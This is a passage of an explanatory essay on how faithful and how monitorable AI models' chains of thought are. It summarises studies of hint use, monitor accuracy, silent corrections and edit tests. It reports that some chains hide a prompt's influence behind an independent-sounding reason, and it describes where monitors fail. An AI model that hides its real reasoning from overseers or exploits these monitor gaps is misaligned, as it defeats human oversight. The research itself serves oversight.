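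The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* concludes more narrowly that the early hint experiments rule out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain. A silent correction rules out the same picture for one value, because the right number reached the answer without passing through the written chain.

### When a model needs its chain

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, treats a chain as a scratchpad rather than a report. METR reasons that a model has little need to write down what it can work out at once, but if it can't do a task without the scratchpad, the work should appear there.

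To test this, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B mathematics problems they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. A right answer therefore meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements of the answer to puzzles that took several steps. METR counted a chain as faithful if it mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out.

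METR found three runs that plausibly failed this standard, out of 21,272 with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain. Human reviewers read only the chains that a model judge had already flagged, so they would not have caught failures that the judge missed. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, and this prompt may have led the models to mention the clues more often.

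A second model then judged from the chain whether a clue had been used. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. It still caught 99% when the clues were so easy that the first model didn't need a chain, even though the chains in those runs often failed to acknowledge the clue. A monitor can thus detect the behaviour from an unfaithful chain. However, if the behaviour occurred in only one run in 1,000, most flags would be false alarms, and only about one in 39 would be right.

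METR's view helps explain why a silent correction in simple arithmetic needn't be alarming. A capable model can find the square root of 169 without writing anything, so a written error there need not keep it from the right answer. The same model would probably have more trouble silently correcting an error in a long plan. But this becomes less reassuring as models learn to do more without a written chain.

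### Measurements of monitoring

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes faithfulness tests as a proxy for what overseers want to know, which is whether someone reading the chain can detect a given behaviour. It asks for direct measurements of this property, called monitorability, in addition to those tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that whenever a harmful action requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in the chain in readable form, though the rest of the chain may contain omissions and slips.

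OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a direct test in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read records of GPT-6 Astra's work and answered questions about it, such as whether a hint had influenced an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the chain, only the actions and outputs, or everything. It did substantially better when it could read the chain than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

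Astra's chains revealed less than Sol's at most lengths. The gap narrowed for longer chains, and OpenAI attributes most of it to Astra writing shorter chains, some of them empty. In two of the tests, long chains also revealed less, and some gave an independent-sounding reason for an answer that a change to the prompt had influenced.

The system card also shows that Astra can solve harder mathematics problems than Sol without a chain. UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, measured the difficulty of the problems each model could solve this way, expressed as working time, and found 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. If a model needs its chain for fewer tasks, METR's 2025 result applies to fewer tasks, and the model could silently correct more kinds of error.

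Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though the new model's chains remained legible. Research on looped models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words, suggests that actions are a poor substitute for chains. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only actions scored much lower overall than monitors that saw the chain. For the smaller of two models, the action-only monitors' score on a legal task fell from 93% to 32% as the number of loops rose from four to eight.

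A revealing chain helps only if the monitor understands it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the first requirement as

*I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*) > 0,

which means that the chain *Z* tells an observer something about the output *O* beyond what the prompt *X* already does. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a real monitor may fail to extract the information.

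In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked three OpenAI models to grade a DeepSeek model's analyses of security flaws in code. The graders saw the code, the chain, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label on 42% of the analyses, while calling every analysis correct would have matched on 53%. Across analyses by three models, the graders labelled only four of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well (κ = 0.56), so the materials contained information the graders could have used.

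In their other experiment, a monitor identified all 22 cases correctly when asked whether a false appeal to authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Researchers therefore can't judge the value of the chain from a monitor's success unless they also test the monitor without the chain.

### An idle step or an idle chain?

A silent correction shows only that one written value didn't determine the answer, which isn't enough to conclude that the model had computed the answer before writing the chain and that the whole chain had no effect on the answer.

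In the triangle chain, the step with the 16 supplies a wrong number, and the answer doesn't depend on that number. But the step also correctly sets up the hypotenuse as the third side to add, and the model may have needed that. For this reason, Barez and colleagues call such a step scaffolding and don't count causal dependence as necessarily broken.

An experimenter could test the number and the plan separately by editing only one of them in the chain each time and letting the model continue. Suppose the chain also contains the line 5² + 12² = 169.

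| Edit | Answer if the model uses the edited text | What an answer of 30 would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Change 16 to 19 | 36 | The written hypotenuse has no effect |
| Change 169 to 196 | 31, if it takes the root again | The 13 doesn't come from the written square |
| Change "add the three sides" to "add the two legs" | 17 | The written plan has no effect either |

If the first edit left the answer at 30 and the others changed it, only one value in the chain would be idle. If none of the edits changed the answer, the case that the whole chain is idle would be much stronger. Asking for the area instead of the perimeter would be a poor test of the plan, because the area is 5 × 12 / 2, which is also 30.

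The earlier insertion experiments give some evidence that models can use only part of a chain. When Phan and colleagues hid the question, their R1 models often used a corrupted chain's numbers but not its results. The models had no other source for the numbers, though, so this doesn't show what they do when they can see the question.

Barez and colleagues also describe evidence that models have redundant internal routes, so another can take over when one is blocked. A step could therefore have mattered in the original run even if editing it changes nothing. A chain may also help through its length alone, even if its text says nothing about how the model reached its answer. Some models solve more problems when they can first produce meaningless dots.

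### What each check can detect

Barez and colleagues want researchers to test faithfulness whenever they present a chain as an explanation. Zaman and Srivastava accept hint tests as one measure among several and recommend adding tests of whether the chain influences the answer. METR and OpenAI measure directly whether a monitor catches the behaviour of interest.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
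|---|---|---|
| Replay the written steps | Silent corrections and other contradictions | A coherent chain written to fit the answer |
| Add a hint and see whether the chain mentions it | Unreported influence of that hint | Every other influence |
| Alter or delete a step | Whether the answer depends on that step | Steps with a backup route |
| Measure the effect of the whole chain | Whether the chain carries influence | Whether it reports that influence |
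| Reword the chain and keep its meaning | Whether the exact wording matters | Causes that the chain leaves out |
| Edit the activations linked to a step | Whether that step has a working counterpart inside the model | Computation spread across many parts |
| Test a monitor with and without the chain | Whether reading the chain helps catch a behaviour | Behaviours outside the test |

Davies and Bearman recommend using several faithfulness tests together because no single one detects every kind of failure. They found that no leading developer publishes results from a comprehensive set.

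Li and colleagues propose that each study list the links its conclusion needs, from the model's computation to the chain, from the chain to the answer, and from both to the monitor's verdict. The study would mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed. The evidence from their own authority experiment supported using the monitor on similar cases, but it did not support showing students the chain as an account of how the model reached its answer.

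Replaying the steps takes the least work of any check in the table and is the only one that needs just the text. It catches the 16 in the triangle example, but not Claude's false account of carrying the 1. Altering a step requires running the model again, several times if its answers vary. The altered text may also be so unlike the model's own writing that the difference alone makes the model behave unusually. Barez and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to distinguish this effect from a real dependence on the step.
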